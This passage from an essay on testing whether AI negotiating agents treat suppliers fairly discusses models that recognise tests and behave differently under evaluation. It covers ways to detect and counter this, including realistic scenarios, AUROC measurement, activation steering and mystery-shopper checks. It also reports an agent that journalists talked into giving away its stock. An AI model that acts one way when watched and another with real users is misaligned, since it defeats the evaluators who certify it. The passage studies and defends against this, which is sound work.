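Chen and colleagues want the law to treat test detection like the "defeat devices" that some car makers used to cheat emissions tests. That would deter a developer from adding software that recognises the games and plays them fairly, but it would do little about a model that has learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

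The evaluator can make the model less likely to recognise the test by using realistic emails, invoices and delivery problems instead of a payoff table. Li and colleagues' method can then be used to measure how well this worked. The evaluator mixes test negotiations with real ones, asks the model to tell them apart, and publishes the AUROC with the test result. An AUROC close to 0.5 means the test is hard for the model to recognise.

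Researchers with access to a model's internals may be able to stop it from behaving differently in tests. In a study by Hua and colleagues, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, researchers adjusted the internal activity of a model trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved in tests as it did with real users. The outside evaluators in Chen and colleagues' proposal might not be able to do this, because access through an interface usually doesn't include the internals.

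None of these methods removes the threat, so an evaluator needs a third verdict besides pass and fail. One outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes a less drastic option, an audit that narrows what the evaluator may claim. An evaluator might certify only that the hotel's agent paid fair prices in negotiations it could usually identify as tests.

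### No real stakes for the model

Economists pay participants because people are more generous with imaginary money. A model doesn't earn anything from its choices, so when a prompt says "You receive £40", it might keep the money or give it away for reasons unrelated to what it would do with a real budget.

This matters less than it seems, because an agent in use doesn't earn anything either. When it pays a grower £65, the hotel gains the money. A test should therefore reproduce the stakes for the hotel and the grower, and real payments to both can do this. The agent should also have to submit the payment itself, not just agree to it.

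The evaluator also needs to know whether the agent treats the consequences as real. Li and colleagues point out that models might behave badly in a simulation because they can tell that their actions have no consequences. An evaluator can test this without deceiving the agent by running some negotiations with real payments and some without, and telling the agent which is which. If it pays growers less when the money is imaginary, only the negotiations with real payments should count. If it pays the same in both, it may not care whether the money is real or it may not believe what it was told, and the evaluator can't tell which from this test.

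### From the test to real deals

An agent that passes every game may still fail at practical tasks. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on shopping for such products. The test measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they treated sellers fairly. But errors can also lead to unfair treatment, because an agent that misreads an invoice can cheat a grower without any preference for doing so.

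Games leave out much of this work because they usually state the payoffs, but even then agents don't always use them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which buyers depend on better-informed experts. In one condition, buyer agents told to be self-interested kept going to experts even though they earned less on average than they would have by staying out. An evaluator who saw only their purchases might mistake this for trust.

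Real counterparties also look for weaknesses and share what they find. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an agent that ran a small shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Such an agent might look generous in a dictator game. Four scripted growers probably wouldn't expose this weakness, because none of them tries to persuade the agent of anything absurd. The evaluator can look for it by offering some human participants a large bonus for getting the highest price they can, and letting them read the transcripts of earlier attempts.

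The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that cooperation in toy games is weak evidence about complex situations. An agent may cooperate only because it isn't competent enough to pursue a goal. The foundation instead proposes measuring separate properties across many tasks, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so is against its interests, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it treats some partners better than others for no good reason. Researchers would then use simulated scenarios to check whether those properties predict the outcome.

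This would help explain why an agent fails. In the hotel test, a measure of impartiality would connect similar behaviour in other tasks with the low price for the grower who gives in. But researchers still have to infer the properties from tasks, so a task's wording, or the agent recognising that it is being tested, can still distort the results. A property that predicts results in a simulation also may not predict them on a farm.

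The only direct way to check the test is to compare its predictions with real deals. Before release, the evaluator should write down what the test predicts, for example that growers will receive 41% of the gain on average. The hotel then lets the agent make 500 small purchases, with a manager who can reverse any of them. Some of the growers work for the evaluator and pose as ordinary suppliers. Because they know their own costs, the evaluator can calculate their share of the gain exactly. If that share differs from the prediction by more than five percentage points, the certificate lapses.

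Mystery shoppers also reduce the problems of recognition and missing stakes, since the agent is making real purchases for its real principal. However, this check is possible only once the agent is in use, and it covers only one agent. Finding out whether the test works in general would require comparing test scores with real conduct for many agents. With 20 agents, a correlation would need to be at least 0.44 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so a weak but useful test could look worthless.

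Records of real deals also leave out growers who were unwilling to negotiate with the agent. Those who expected unfair treatment may have sold their vegetables to someone else, and the hotel would have to ask them why they did.
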